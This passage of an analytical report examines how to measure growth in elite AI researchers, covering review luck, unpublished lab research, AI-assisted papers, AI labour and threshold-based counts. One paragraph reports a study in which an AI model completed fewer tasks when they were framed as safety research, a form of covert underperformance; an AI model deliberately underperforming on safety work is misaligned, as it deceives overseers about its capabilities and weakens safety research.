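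If reviewing became less reliable, the number of unique authors could rise slightly without any increase in accepted papers. Perfectly reliable reviewers might accept several papers from the same few strong teams, whereas luck spreads acceptances among more authors.

The loss of quality affects the growth rate only if it changes over time, and so far the change looks modest. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the share of accepted papers that belong fell by about 1.8% a year between 2023 and 2026, while the number of papers ICLR accepted rose by about 50% a year. Correcting for the decline would therefore hardly affect the growth rate. But this correction covers only luck in reviewing, not changes in the quality of submissions.

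Luck is a much bigger problem when the goal is to identify individual researchers. Cortes and Lawrence warn against using the number of papers at top conferences to judge individuals, especially people early in their careers, whose records are too short for good and bad luck to even out.

### Asking for more than one paper

The last two rows of the table show that requiring more acceptances helps. If everyone submits five papers and needs three acceptances, the strong share rises from 14% to 57%, but the stricter rule excludes about a third of the strong researchers. An analyst could instead count people who had a paper in at least three of the past five years. If everyone submitted one paper a year, the numbers would be the same as in the last row.

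Requiring acceptances over several years doesn't stop people from qualifying just by submitting many papers. A weak researcher who submits five papers every year has a 67% chance of at least one acceptance each year, and so an 80% chance of succeeding in at least three years out of five. Comparing each person's acceptances with their submissions would be better. ICLR makes this possible because it publishes rejected papers too, but NeurIPS keeps them confidential unless the authors agree to release them.

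A rule that requires a long record also excludes newcomers, however good they are. If the field grows by 30% a year and nobody leaves, only about 35% of its members have been in it for the full five years. The resulting count would be slow to show a sudden influx of talent. Conferences have the same problem when they limit submissions based on past success. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), an earlier paper by Arbuzov and colleagues, points out that such rules burden new authors by design. In its simulation, the newest authors lead 29% of submissions.

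Counting repeated acceptances reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for an advantage that a person has every year. Tran and colleagues found that among ICLR 2020 papers with the same review scores, area chairs were more likely to accept those whose last author had a strong citation record. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT or Cornell who had posted their paper online under their own names had an advantage worth about 0.67 points on the average review score. Skill at dealing with reviewers may also help. Jung and colleagues found that ICLR accepted about a third of borderline papers, and was more likely to accept them when the authors replied to reviewers quickly and at length. Some of these authors may have done better work than their scores suggested. But to the extent that reputation or persuasion got their papers accepted, requiring three papers instead of one would favour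 them even more.

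## Correcting for unpublished work and AI-written papers

Requiring three papers instead of one still counts only people who publish. Some of the strongest researchers now work for companies that leave many of their results unpublished, so they drop off the author lists and the count of top researchers grows too slowly. Meanwhile, AI tools have made papers much quicker to write, so the people who do publish can appear more often, which makes the count grow too fast. Both errors have become more serious since 2023, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

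### How much the leading labs still publish

The best-documented case is Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had begun to vet papers more strictly. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and its competitors built on it.

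The vetting affects a growth estimate more than the delay does, because a paper that fails the vetting never appears. If a lab's output grows by 30% a year, holding every paper back for six months lowers each year's total by about 12%, but after the first year the total grows as fast as before.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used fractional counting to compare institutions by how many generative AI papers they published from January 2020 to March 2025.

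| Institution | Papers (fractional) | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Six American universities together | 3,578 | 22 |

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell across the board between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google. They suggest that Google held papers back for competitive reasons, but also that DeepMind had taken on more product work.

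Their data also show how easily a standard database can miss lab research. OpenAlex, their main source, had no papers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so they collected those from Anthropic's website. They didn't do the same for Meta, so its total is probably too low. An OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations also seems to be missing from their results.

Companies' share of conference papers began to fall before 2023. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports that industry funded 11% of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, they report that the share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined since.

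Companies could have lost share while publishing more papers, because the five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. Coakley and colleagues sometimes describe the decline as a fall in the number of industry papers, but their chart shows only percentages. They suspect that the papers companies still submit are essentially academic research, or work that no longer gives them an advantage. If so, the researchers who work most closely on the companies' most valuable systems are the most likely to be missing from counts of conference authors.

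Startups publish even less. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team studied 317 private AI startups worth more than $1 billion each and counted papers and preprints on which an employee was the first or corresponding author. More than half had none, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (Xu, 2026), an article in China Science Daily. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight people there had five or more such papers.

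That comparison is a little unfair, since many of the 4,500 don't do research and the team didn't count blog posts or technical reports, where AI companies put many of their results. But the reasons for secrecy seem likely to last. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, points out that a drug company can patent a finding and publish it, while an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their systems can publish, because they worry about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

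### What the missing people do to the numbers

The Economist notes this problem in its own sample of NeurIPS 2025 authors, 37% of whom worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. It cautions that America's leading talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive labs. But Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, and China's practice of releasing models openly may also encourage them to publish.

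The five-point gap corresponds to about 1,300 people if it applies to all 25,677 authors. The two countries would be level if American labs had another 1,300 researchers of NeurIPS standard who published nothing there that year, and China had none. China surely has some too, and nobody knows how many either country has. But 1,300 is not many compared with OpenAI's staff alone, so China's lead at the conference is weak evidence of a lead in talent.

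Changes in author counts over time are also hard to interpret. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Google was the top institution for NeurIPS authors in 2022, and Peking University was in 2025. Google may have lost researchers or let them publish less, or Chinese universities may have grown faster.

Leaving out researchers who don't publish distorts measured worldwide growth more when the elite is defined more narrowly. The number of NeurIPS authors grew by about 31% a year between 2019 and 2025. If 3,000 people of the same standard were missing in 2025 and none in 2019, the true rate would be 34%, a small correction. But suppose the field had 500 truly outstanding researchers in 2019 and 1,000 in 2025, and 400 of the 1,000 had stopped publishing. The true growth rate would be 12% a year, but a count based on papers would show 3%.

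The narrow case seems to deserve more attention, because the five companies' papers averaged 78 citations and the universities' papers 22. Some of that difference must come from the companies' fame and computing power, but labs that pay so much for talent are unlikely to employ only average researchers.

### Finding researchers without their papers

Companies often name the people who worked on a model when they release it. The Economist studied the 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese undergraduate degree. The 483 include marketing, design and leadership staff, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's researchers are much less likely to come from China. If half of the 483 were not researchers and none of that half had a Chinese degree, the share among the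 researchers would be 30%.

Contributor lists are worse still for measuring growth. The number of people credited rose from 31 authors for GPT-3 in 2020 to 483 contributors for GPT-5 five years later, or 73% a year, but this mostly reflects the expansion of one company and a broader idea of who deserves credit. A lab can also change its rule for who gets listed on the next model, or publish no list.

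An analyst can try to identify the strongest contributors by their citation counts, as Johnston and Zegart did for the Chinese company DeepSeek in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*. When they updated their figures, the contributors' median citation count had risen from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers quickly took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. Everyone named on a heavily cited model report gains the same citations from it, so those citations don't show who on a large team contributed most.

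Employment profiles can show where people went after they stopped publishing. The data company Zeki found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. Those rules can't be everyone's main reason for leaving, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published far fewer papers than Google.

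These profiles would be most useful for tracing former authors. An analyst could draw a random sample of people who published at NeurIPS between 2019 and 2022 but not since, and look up where they work now. The ones at AI labs are probably still doing research, and the analyst could add them back to the count. This would still miss people who joined a lab straight from university and never published. The analyst would also have to judge who is a researcher, because labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic give engineers and scientists the same title, "member of technical staff".

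The crudest substitute is to multiply a lab's total staff by a guess at the share who do research. For OpenAI, guessing 10% gives 450 people and guessing 40% gives 1,800. Adding such an estimate to the conference count would also count some people twice. AI World notes that many leading NeurIPS authors hold posts at both a university and a major lab.

### Results without named authors

Some results now appear without the names of the people who produced them. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Software that counted author names would miss everyone at OpenAI who worked on such a paper and would count Claude as a researcher.

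Other results don't begin as papers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a tweet to announce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra (Hammersley, 2026, *Frontier models, transparency and trust*). These examples come from mathematics, so they hardly affect a count of NeurIPS authors yet. The effect would be large if the labs began to sign their machine-learning papers in the same way.

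### When papers become cheaper to write

ICLR reviewed 18,791 papers for its 2026 conference and 40,458 for 2027. If the growth of 2023 to 2025 had continued, it would have received about 26,400 for 2027, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. The extra 14,000 are more than a third of the 2027 total. Arbuzov and colleagues stress that their data don't test whether AI writing tools caused the increase, as many people believe. Researchers may also have moved from other conferences or resubmitted papers that other conferences had rejected, or there may be more researchers.

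Conferences tend to accept a fairly steady share of submissions, so most of a rise in submissions carries over to the number of accepted authors. If ICLR accepts the same share of reviewed papers as in 2026, it will accept about 11,500, more than twice as many as the year before, though the number of excellent researchers can't have doubled in that time.

Mathematics offers a closer look at a sudden rise. Contaldi (2026) compared all the mathematics papers posted on arXiv in September 2025 and September 2026, leaving out those also listed under computer science. The number of papers is

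papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper.

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, so each part accounts for a share of the growth.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 | 100% |
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 15% |

The whole 67% increase could come from the same mathematicians publishing more often, because here too, people who write more papers are more likely to be on the list. Suppose there are 40,000 mathematicians and each has a 20% chance of appearing in a month, so the list has about 8,000 names. If better tools raise the chance to 33%, the list will have about 13,200 names, even though nobody has joined the field. If everyone is equally productive and papers arrive at random, the number of papers per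 listed author would rise from 1.12 to 1.21, which is close to what Contaldi found. Counting distinct authors over a full year or longer would help to show how much of the increase came from new mathematicians.

Contaldi thinks AI systems that can work for long periods on their own probably caused the rise. It followed the release of several such systems in late 2025, was larger in theoretical fields than in experimental ones, and didn't come from just a few people posting large numbers of papers. But Contaldi didn't try to detect which papers AI had helped to write, and warns that an unrelated change in theoretical fields could have produced the same pattern. In the one survey available, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding agent, although their output rose the most. The data also don't measure the quality of the extra papers.

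In AI research, by contrast, preprints in arXiv's main category grew by 47% a year between January 2022 and November 2025, which Contaldi attributes to the expansion of the field. They were then about 5% below that trend, and those on language processing were 21% below. If writing tools were the main reason for ICLR's surge, AI preprints would probably have jumped too, unless researchers sent the extra papers to ICLR without posting them. AI researchers may also have adopted the tools earlier and more gradually, so that the 47% already includes the tools' effect.

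AI tools could eventually push author counts down. In Contaldi's data, the share of mathematics papers with a single author rose from 29% to 37% in a year. If established researchers now use AI for work they once gave to students, those students will disappear from the author lists, though the data don't include career stage.

### AI systems as research labour

An effort-based prior uses the researcher-year as its unit, which makes sense as long as one person produces a roughly stable amount of research in a year. AI can change that amount quickly. For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in 3.75 hours, with about 60 interactions from Contaldi, who estimates that this would usually have taken at least a working week. An author count doesn't capture the difference, because it would be one either way.

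Labs report cases with even less human work. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, with no human input. The result overturned a central assumption about how hard such problems are, but a researcher-year count would show almost no effort behind it.

One remedy is to add AI labour to human labour:

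total effort = *H* + *k* × *A*,

where *H* is the number of researcher-years, *A* is the amount of work by AI systems, and *k* converts that work into researcher-years. Suppose that *H* grows by 20% in a year, while AI's contribution rises from a tenth of the human one to half of it. Total effort then grows by 64%, more than three times as fast as the headcount.

Nobody knows *k*, and it probably isn't constant. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing tool. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. But an hour of an agent's work may replace anywhere from ten seconds to ten hours of a biologist's. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez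 Mestre, a researcher whose former team had made a similar unpublished finding, suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

The same AI system can produce different amounts of work on similar tasks. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks described as AI capabilities research, but only about 10% on matched tasks described as safety research.

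The supply of AI labour also depends on chips rather than on how many people enter the field. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A headcount can still be used for the decades when people did nearly all the research, but extending its growth rate into the future is much harder to justify, however carefully the analyst has chosen which researchers count as elite.

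### Growth with and without the recent years

Since no one can yet correct for secrecy, AI-written papers or AI labour, an analyst should calculate growth with and without the years after 2022 and report both results. The table does this with the paper and author counts from earlier sections. MacroPolo's edition for 2022 gives only national shares, so the author row uses Azad and Banu's count for 2023 as its dividing point.

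| Series | Growth per year up to 2022 | Growth per year over the whole series | Growth per year after 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS papers, 2014–2026 | 26% | 28% | 31% |
| ICLR papers, 2017–2026 | 41% | 44% | 49% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2009–2025 | 23% (to 2023) | 25% | 41% (from 2023) |

The recent years raise the long-run rates by only two or three percentage points, because they are a small part of each series. They matter much more for forecasts of the next few years based on the latest growth. The 41% figure for authors is especially uncertain, since it covers only two years and the two counts may include different tracks. If the 2023 count covers only the main track, scaling the 2025 total down to match gives 34%.

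The earlier figure isn't necessarily right, because AI research did grow after 2022, and leaving those years out removes that growth along with the distortion. A large gap between the two figures would show only that the result depends on the disputed years.

The cut-off should be based on when authors submitted their papers. Authors submit to ICLR in the autumn before the conference, so the ICLR 2023 papers mostly predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. The choice of final year will soon matter more. If ICLR accepts 11,500 papers for 2027, including that year will raise its annual growth rate since 2022 from 49% to 60%.

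## Comparing elite growth with headcount growth

An elite defined as a fixed number of researchers, such as the top 100, can't grow, and one defined as a fixed share, such as the top 1%, grows exactly as fast as the field. Only a count of researchers above a fixed threshold, such as a minimum number of papers or citations, can therefore give a forecaster information that headcount growth doesn't. But the growth rate of that count is very sensitive to small changes in researchers' output.

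### What a fixed bar does to growth

Near the top, output per researcher roughly follows a Pareto distribution, in which the share of people who produce more than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α. Here *m* is the smallest output anyone has, and α sets how quickly people thin out towards the top, so a large α means few stars. In a field of *N* people with a bar at *B*,

people above the bar = *N* × (*m*/*B*)^α.

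If the field grows at a rate *g* and everyone's output grows at a rate *h*, then *N* rises by a factor of 1 + *g* and *m* by a factor of 1 + *h*, while *B* stays where it is. The number of people above the bar therefore grows at a rate of

(1 + *g*)(1 + *h*)^α − 1.

If output doesn't change, this is just *g*. If output rises, the elite grows faster than the field, and α magnifies the difference.

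Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, a minimum output of 1 point, a bar at 10 points and an α of 2. Each year, its headcount grows by 20% and everyone's output grows by 5%.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10,000 | 12,000 | 61,917 |
| Share above the bar | 1.00% | 1.10% | 2.65% |
| People above the bar | 100 | 132 | 1,643 |

The elite grows by 32% a year, 12 percentage points faster than headcount. This gap is real if people do 5% more good research every year, but not if points have merely become easier to earn. Citations illustrate how large the second effect could be. In Rangarajan and Krishnan's data, the reference lists of NeurIPS papers grew by about 4.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. If citations per researcher rose at that rate for that reason alone, the elite above a fixed citation bar, with the same α, would grow by 9% a year even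 if the field stayed the same size.

Under the same formula, the elite grows by only 8% a year if everyone's output falls by 5% a year, and doesn't grow at all if output falls by 8.7% a year.

More people can also pass the bar if output becomes more unequal, even if average output stays the same. Lowering α from 2 to 1.9 with the same average raises the share above the bar from 1% to 1.14%.

Clarivate has used a rule that falls between a fixed number and a fixed share. Its *Highly Cited Researchers 2018* (2018) explains that the number of people chosen in each field depends on the square root of the number of authors on that field's highly cited papers. When the number of those authors grows by 20%, the list grows by 9.5%. Clarivate used the same rule for papers from 2012 to 2022. Under Price's law, an old claim that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors,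 the elite would also grow at about half the field's rate.

A quality-weighted headcount is the sum of everyone's weights, which equals the number of people times their average weight. If the number of people grows at a rate *g* and average quality changes at a rate *q*, the total grows at a rate of (1 + *g*)(1 + *q*) − 1. Its growth differs from raw headcount growth only if average quality changes, however unequal the researchers are. With 20% growth in people and a 5% fall in average quality, the total grows by 14%.

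The weights need to be on the same scale every year. If an analyst resets the average weight to 1 each year, as when normalising citations, the weighted total equals the raw headcount.

### The growth rates side by side

The table below combines the conference counts with three other kinds of data. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI papers in the OpenAlex database for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tracks people who published computer-science papers on arXiv, at ICLR and in DBLP from 2010 to 2025. Clarivate's list, which covers all sciences, grew from about 6,000 people in 2018 to 6,868 in 2025 (the total reported by HKU).

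| What the series counts | Cut-off rule | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in OpenAlex | None | 2013–2024 | 9% |
| arXiv authors, all computer science | None | 2021–2025 | 19% |
| arXiv authors, eight AI categories | None | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | 34% |
| Authors submitting to ICLR | None | 2017–2025 | 50% |
| NeurIPS papers | Acceptance | 1990–2000 | 1% |
| NeurIPS papers | Acceptance | 2014–2024 | 26% |
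| NeurIPS authors | Acceptance | 2009–2018 | 21% |
| NeurIPS authors | Acceptance | 2018–2025 | 31% |
| NeurIPS oral papers | Choice for a talk | 2014–2024 | 12% |
| NeurIPS oral papers | Choice for a talk | 2020–2025 | −6% |
| NeurIPS oral authors (rough estimate) | Choice for a talk | 2018–2025 | 19% |
| arXiv authors with more than four papers' worth of credit in a year (rough estimate) | Fixed bar | 2021–2025 | 33% |
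| Clarivate's list | Square root of author numbers for much of the period | 2018–2025 | 2% |
| Dongbi's top hundred | Fixed number | Any | 0% |

The growth rate of AI talent in this table could be almost anything between 0% and 50%, depending on which row you use. The NeurIPS rows are the easiest to explain.

### Why authors follow the field and speakers don't

NeurIPS accepts a fairly steady share of submissions, so its number of authors grows roughly in line with submissions, with some extra growth from larger teams. Submissions and accepted papers both rose 12.9-fold from 2014 to 2025, based on Paper Copilot's tally for 2014 and the NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet for 2025.

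The number of papers NeurIPS accepts used to be nearly constant. It was 143 in 1990 and 152 in 2000, and it stayed between 150 and 152 from 1995 to 2000, presumably because the organisers had a programme of a set size to fill. Meanwhile, AI research was growing faster. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, Sinick and a co-author found that the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years until 1995 and then grew by about 50% every five years, or 8% a year.

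A long NeurIPS series mixes two cut-off rules, because the conference accepted a fixed number of papers in the 1990s and has since accepted a nearly fixed share of submissions. Between 1987 and 2024, accepted papers grew by an average of 11% a year. Author slots, which count a person once for each paper, grew by about 14% a year because the number of authors per paper also rose. Neither average describes any single decade well, which makes them hard to use in a forecast covering several decades.

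Even in recent years, a single conference's growth has tracked the field's growth only loosely. Although IJCAI, NeurIPS and ICLR draw on the same pool of AI researchers, Ma and colleagues report that their accepted papers grew by an average of 5%, 26% and 55% a year, respectively, between 2014 and 2024.

The number of oral presentations can barely grow with the field because conferences have limited time for talks. NeurIPS chose 1.2% of submissions as orals in 2014 and 0.4% in 2025. The number of orals also varies so much from year to year that its growth rate depends mostly on which years an analyst picks. NeurIPS had 15 orals in 2015, 106 in 2020 and 77 in 2025, so the elite by this measure grew by 48% a year in the first half of that decade and shrank by 6% a year in the second. The 2020 peak came at an online conference, where rooms didn't limit the number of talks, but the 2021 conference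 was also online and had only 55 orals.

The row for oral authors is a rough estimate. MacroPolo counted 113 oral authors in 2018. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (dipplestix, 2025) found that NeurIPS orals have averaged five authors, which would make about 385 authors for the 77 orals of 2025, or slightly fewer if some people had two. By this estimate, the number of authors grew 3.4-fold while the number of talks grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes from larger teams, since the 2018 orals averaged fewer than four authors.

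### More authors, not more papers per author

Li and colleagues asked whether the boom in computer-science papers came from more people or from more work per person. They used fractional counting, so that

papers = authors × average fractional papers per author.

Logarithms then divide the growth between the two parts, as they did for Contaldi's mathematics papers. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of people with at least one computer-science paper on arXiv rose from 155,620 to 308,583, while the average number of fractional papers per author fell from 0.498 to 0.493. The increase in authors therefore accounts for slightly over 100% of the growth in papers, and the small drop in the average offsets the excess.

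In the eight AI categories, growth in authors between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025 accounts for 103% of the growth in papers. When Li and colleagues counted only first authors, to rule out an effect of larger teams, the share was still 97%. At ICLR, submissions rose 23.9-fold from 2017 to 2025, and the number of submitting authors rose 25-fold.

New authors account for 99% of the growth from 2022 to 2025 under fractional counting and 91% under first-author counting, even though many people expected researchers to start writing more papers each after the release of ChatGPT. The lower first-author figure suggests that people began to lead somewhat more papers each. Some of the new authors may also have already been in the field and now publish often enough to appear every year.

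The average stayed steady even though the mix of authors changed a lot. Li and colleagues grouped the authors by whether they published only in 2021, only in 2025 or in both years. The last column is each group's size multiplied by its average.

| Group | Authors | Average fractional papers, 2021 | Average fractional papers, 2025 | Total papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 | 66,900 |
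| Back after a gap in 2021 | 36,574 | – | 0.49 | 18,000 |
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 67,300 |
| Active in 2021 only | 87,539 | 0.34 | – | – |

People who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their average output by 41%. But their share of authors fell from 44% to 22% because so many newcomers had arrived, and newcomers produced a third as much on average. If the mix had stayed as it was in 2021, the overall average would have risen by about a quarter. As a group, the newcomers wrote almost exactly as much as the continuing authors.

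This is not good evidence that the boom has brought in weaker researchers, because the newcomers' average of 0.33 is almost the same as the 0.34 of people who published in 2021 but not in 2025. Every year's author list includes many people, often students, who help with only one paper. The rise among continuing authors is also partly due to age, since a doctoral student in 2021 may have students of their own by 2025.

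Low fractional output mostly reflects large teams. Of the authors with less than a quarter of a paper in 2025, 90% had one paper with at least five authors. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of authors at this level rose from 47% to 57% among newcomers, and also from 20% to 27% among people with at least four years on arXiv.

Li and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer-science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. The largest group of these newcomers had published in computer science. In 2024, 26,104 came from other fields, 40% of them from the life sciences and medicine and 35% from engineering. The yearly number from other fields rose 20-fold between 2010 and 2024, compared with sevenfold for people who had already published in computer science. A cancer researcher who uses a neural network to read scans may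 be an excellent researcher but contribute little to AI itself.

Posting on arXiv has also become more common, which makes the field seem to have grown faster than it did. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of computer-science papers on arXiv rose 12.3-fold, while formal publications in DBLP only doubled. By Li and colleagues' figures, the number of authors grew by about 23% a year on arXiv and 7% a year in DBLP between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023. Much of computer science has grown more slowly than AI, but both counts are meant to cover all of computer science, so most of the gap must come from which papers each source includes.

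Turnover also makes headcount overstate research effort, which is a problem for forecasters. About 56% of 2021 authors had no computer-science paper on arXiv in 2025. Among people who published their first computer-science paper with an established co-author, 41% published another in the third year afterwards, compared with 28% of those whose co-authors were all newcomers. A headcount treats each year in which a person appears as a full researcher-year, though a student who spent one summer on a project did perhaps a quarter of that work. This inflates the level of the headcount much more than its growth rate, unless brief contributions have become more common.

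### The most productive authors

Li and colleagues also count the people above a fixed bar of more than four fractional papers in a year, which takes more than twenty papers if each has five authors. In 2025, 2,512 people, or 0.8% of all authors, cleared that bar. They were credited with 17,354 of about 152,200 papers, or 11.4%. Price's law predicts that only 556 people would be credited with half of the papers, so it fails badly here.

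Li and colleagues don't give the size of this group in 2021, but it can be estimated from their other figures. Dividing the group's 17,354 papers by all 308,583 authors gives 0.0562 papers per author in 2025. Li and colleagues report that this ratio rose by 0.0209 from 2021, so it must have been 0.0353 in 2021. Multiplying that by the year's 155,620 authors gives about 5,500 papers, or 7% of the 2021 total.

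Everyone in the 2021 group had more than four papers, so fewer than 1,375 people can have written those 5,500 papers. The group had at least 558 members, because 558 people in the 2025 group were also above the threshold in 2021. If members averaged 6.9 papers, as in 2025, the group had about 800.

The number of very productive authors therefore grew by between 16% and 46% a year, or by about 33% if the group started with 800 people. The total number of authors grew by 19% a year. The two rates would be equal only if members of the group had averaged 4.3 papers in 2021, barely above the group's threshold. That is implausible, because the group's average four years later was 6.9. So the number of very productive authors almost certainly grew faster than the field.

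The elite group grew faster than headcount, even though average output stood still, because output became more unequal. The variance of fractional output rose by 61% between 2021 and 2025, the largest four-year increase since 2010. Researchers above the four-paper bar averaged 6.9 papers, which corresponds to an α of about 2.4 in the Pareto formula. A thinner tail in 2021 would account for the group's smaller size that year.

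Most of the group's papers in 2025 (59%) came from people who had published in 2021 but were not yet above the bar, rather than from the same stars producing more. Among people who had been equally productive in the past, some pulled ahead while others fell back. Li and colleagues took the top 5% of authors by first-author papers in 2018–2020 and followed those who published as first author in both 2021 and 2025. Their average output rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two papers a year.

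### What the number of papers can't show

A quality-weighted headcount that weights each researcher by fractional output equals the number of papers. On arXiv, the number of papers grew by 18.4% a year from 2021 to 2025 and the raw headcount by 18.7%, so the weighting would barely change the growth rate.

But paper counts are a poor measure of quality. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer has eight authors, so each gets credit for an eighth of a paper. An author with no other papers that year would fall into Li and colleagues' low-output group, even though the paper has 184,033 citations in dipplestix's data. The paper was a spotlight rather than an oral, so a count of oral authors would also have missed it.

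The people above the bar of four may include some of the best researchers in the field, but the bar doesn't select for quality. arXiv doesn't peer-review papers, so someone who posts five mediocre papers alone each year passes easily. So does the head of a large laboratory whose students write thirty. Writing tools could have helped a few people produce many more papers from 2023 on without improving their ideas. Li and colleagues suggest unequal access to AI and unequal skill in using it as possible reasons for the widening gaps, but they tested neither.

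The 33% annual growth in very productive authors has at least two possible explanations. The number of outstanding people may have risen faster than the field, or a given amount of good research may now produce more papers. To tell these apart, an analyst would have to check whether the people who reached the threshold between 2021 and 2025 also wrote more papers that other researchers found important. The newest papers are too recent to judge by citations.

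### How many AI researchers are there?

The raw headcount, used so far as the baseline for measuring the elite, is uncertain. Published estimates for the two largest countries differ by far more than counting errors could plausibly explain.

| Estimate | Who counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Science, July 2025 | Active AI researchers, from a database of publications | 30,000 | – |
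| Digital Science, later figures | Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 |
| Dongbi and UNIDO, for 2024 | AI researchers | 52,000 | 63,000 |
| Zeki, for 2025 | Authors of AI research, datasets and models, and inventors | Not covered | 220,520 |

The first row comes from Ellis (2025), *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, and the Dongbi figures come from Asia Business Daily's *Half of the World's Top 100 AI Talents Are Chinese*. Stanford HAI published Zeki's count of 220,520 people for the United States, sixteen times Digital Science's count. Stanford HAI's charts label these people "top" AI authors and inventors, though Dongbi puts the whole American AI research workforce at less than a third of that number. Dongbi and Digital Science also disagree on which country has more researchers.

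Joining these estimates would not produce a meaningful series. Digital Science's numbers for China rose by 70% between the two reports. The workforce couldn't have grown that much in so short a time, so the company probably changed what it counted.

Dongbi at least gives figures for two years, apparently on the same basis. It puts the number of AI researchers in China at under 10,000 in 2015 and 52,000 in 2024, a rise of at least 20% a year. But its 2024 figures are hard to reconcile with the dataset behind its top hundred, which Peng describes as some 96,000 papers over ten years by nearly 200,000 people. Even if a quarter of those papers had appeared in 2024, reaching the combined total of 115,000 researchers for China and the United States would require nearly five different people per paper, all of them in those two countries.

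Dongbi may have used a wider set of papers for its headcounts. Or its figure for 2024 may include everyone who had published since 2015, in which case the headcount would have risen every year even if the number of active researchers had stayed the same.

Paper counts vary just as much, and their definitions are easier to see. Digital Science found 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024. Stanford HAI found 258,000, using software that assigns English-language computer-science papers to topics by their titles and abstracts. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports on a white paper that also covered the use of AI in other sciences. It gives China's output as 273,900 AI papers, or 29% of the world total, which implies about 944,000 papers worldwide, almost sixteen times Digital Science's count.

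Despite this, the two narrower counts give similar growth rates. Digital Science's total grew by about 8% a year from 2000 to 2024, and Stanford HAI's grew by 9% a year from 2013. But the periods differ, and China's output in the white paper grew by at least 18% a year from 2015.

About a decade before most of these estimates, Sinick and his co-author wanted to measure "quality-adjusted researcher years", which is much the same as a quality-weighted headcount. Microsoft's academic search engine then listed 260,000 authors under artificial intelligence, while one professional society for AI had just over 1,000 members and another, for computational intelligence, had about 7,000. AI made up about 10% of computer-science publications, or 20% if machine learning, computer vision and language processing were counted as AI, as they usually are now. In Stanford HAI's data for 2024 the share is 41%,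 but it is not known how much of that rise is growth and how much is a broader definition.

They didn't arrive at a growth rate for AI researchers. The closest figure they gave was 3.3% a year for researchers of all kinds in rich countries between 1995 and 2005, which they called a very weak proxy.

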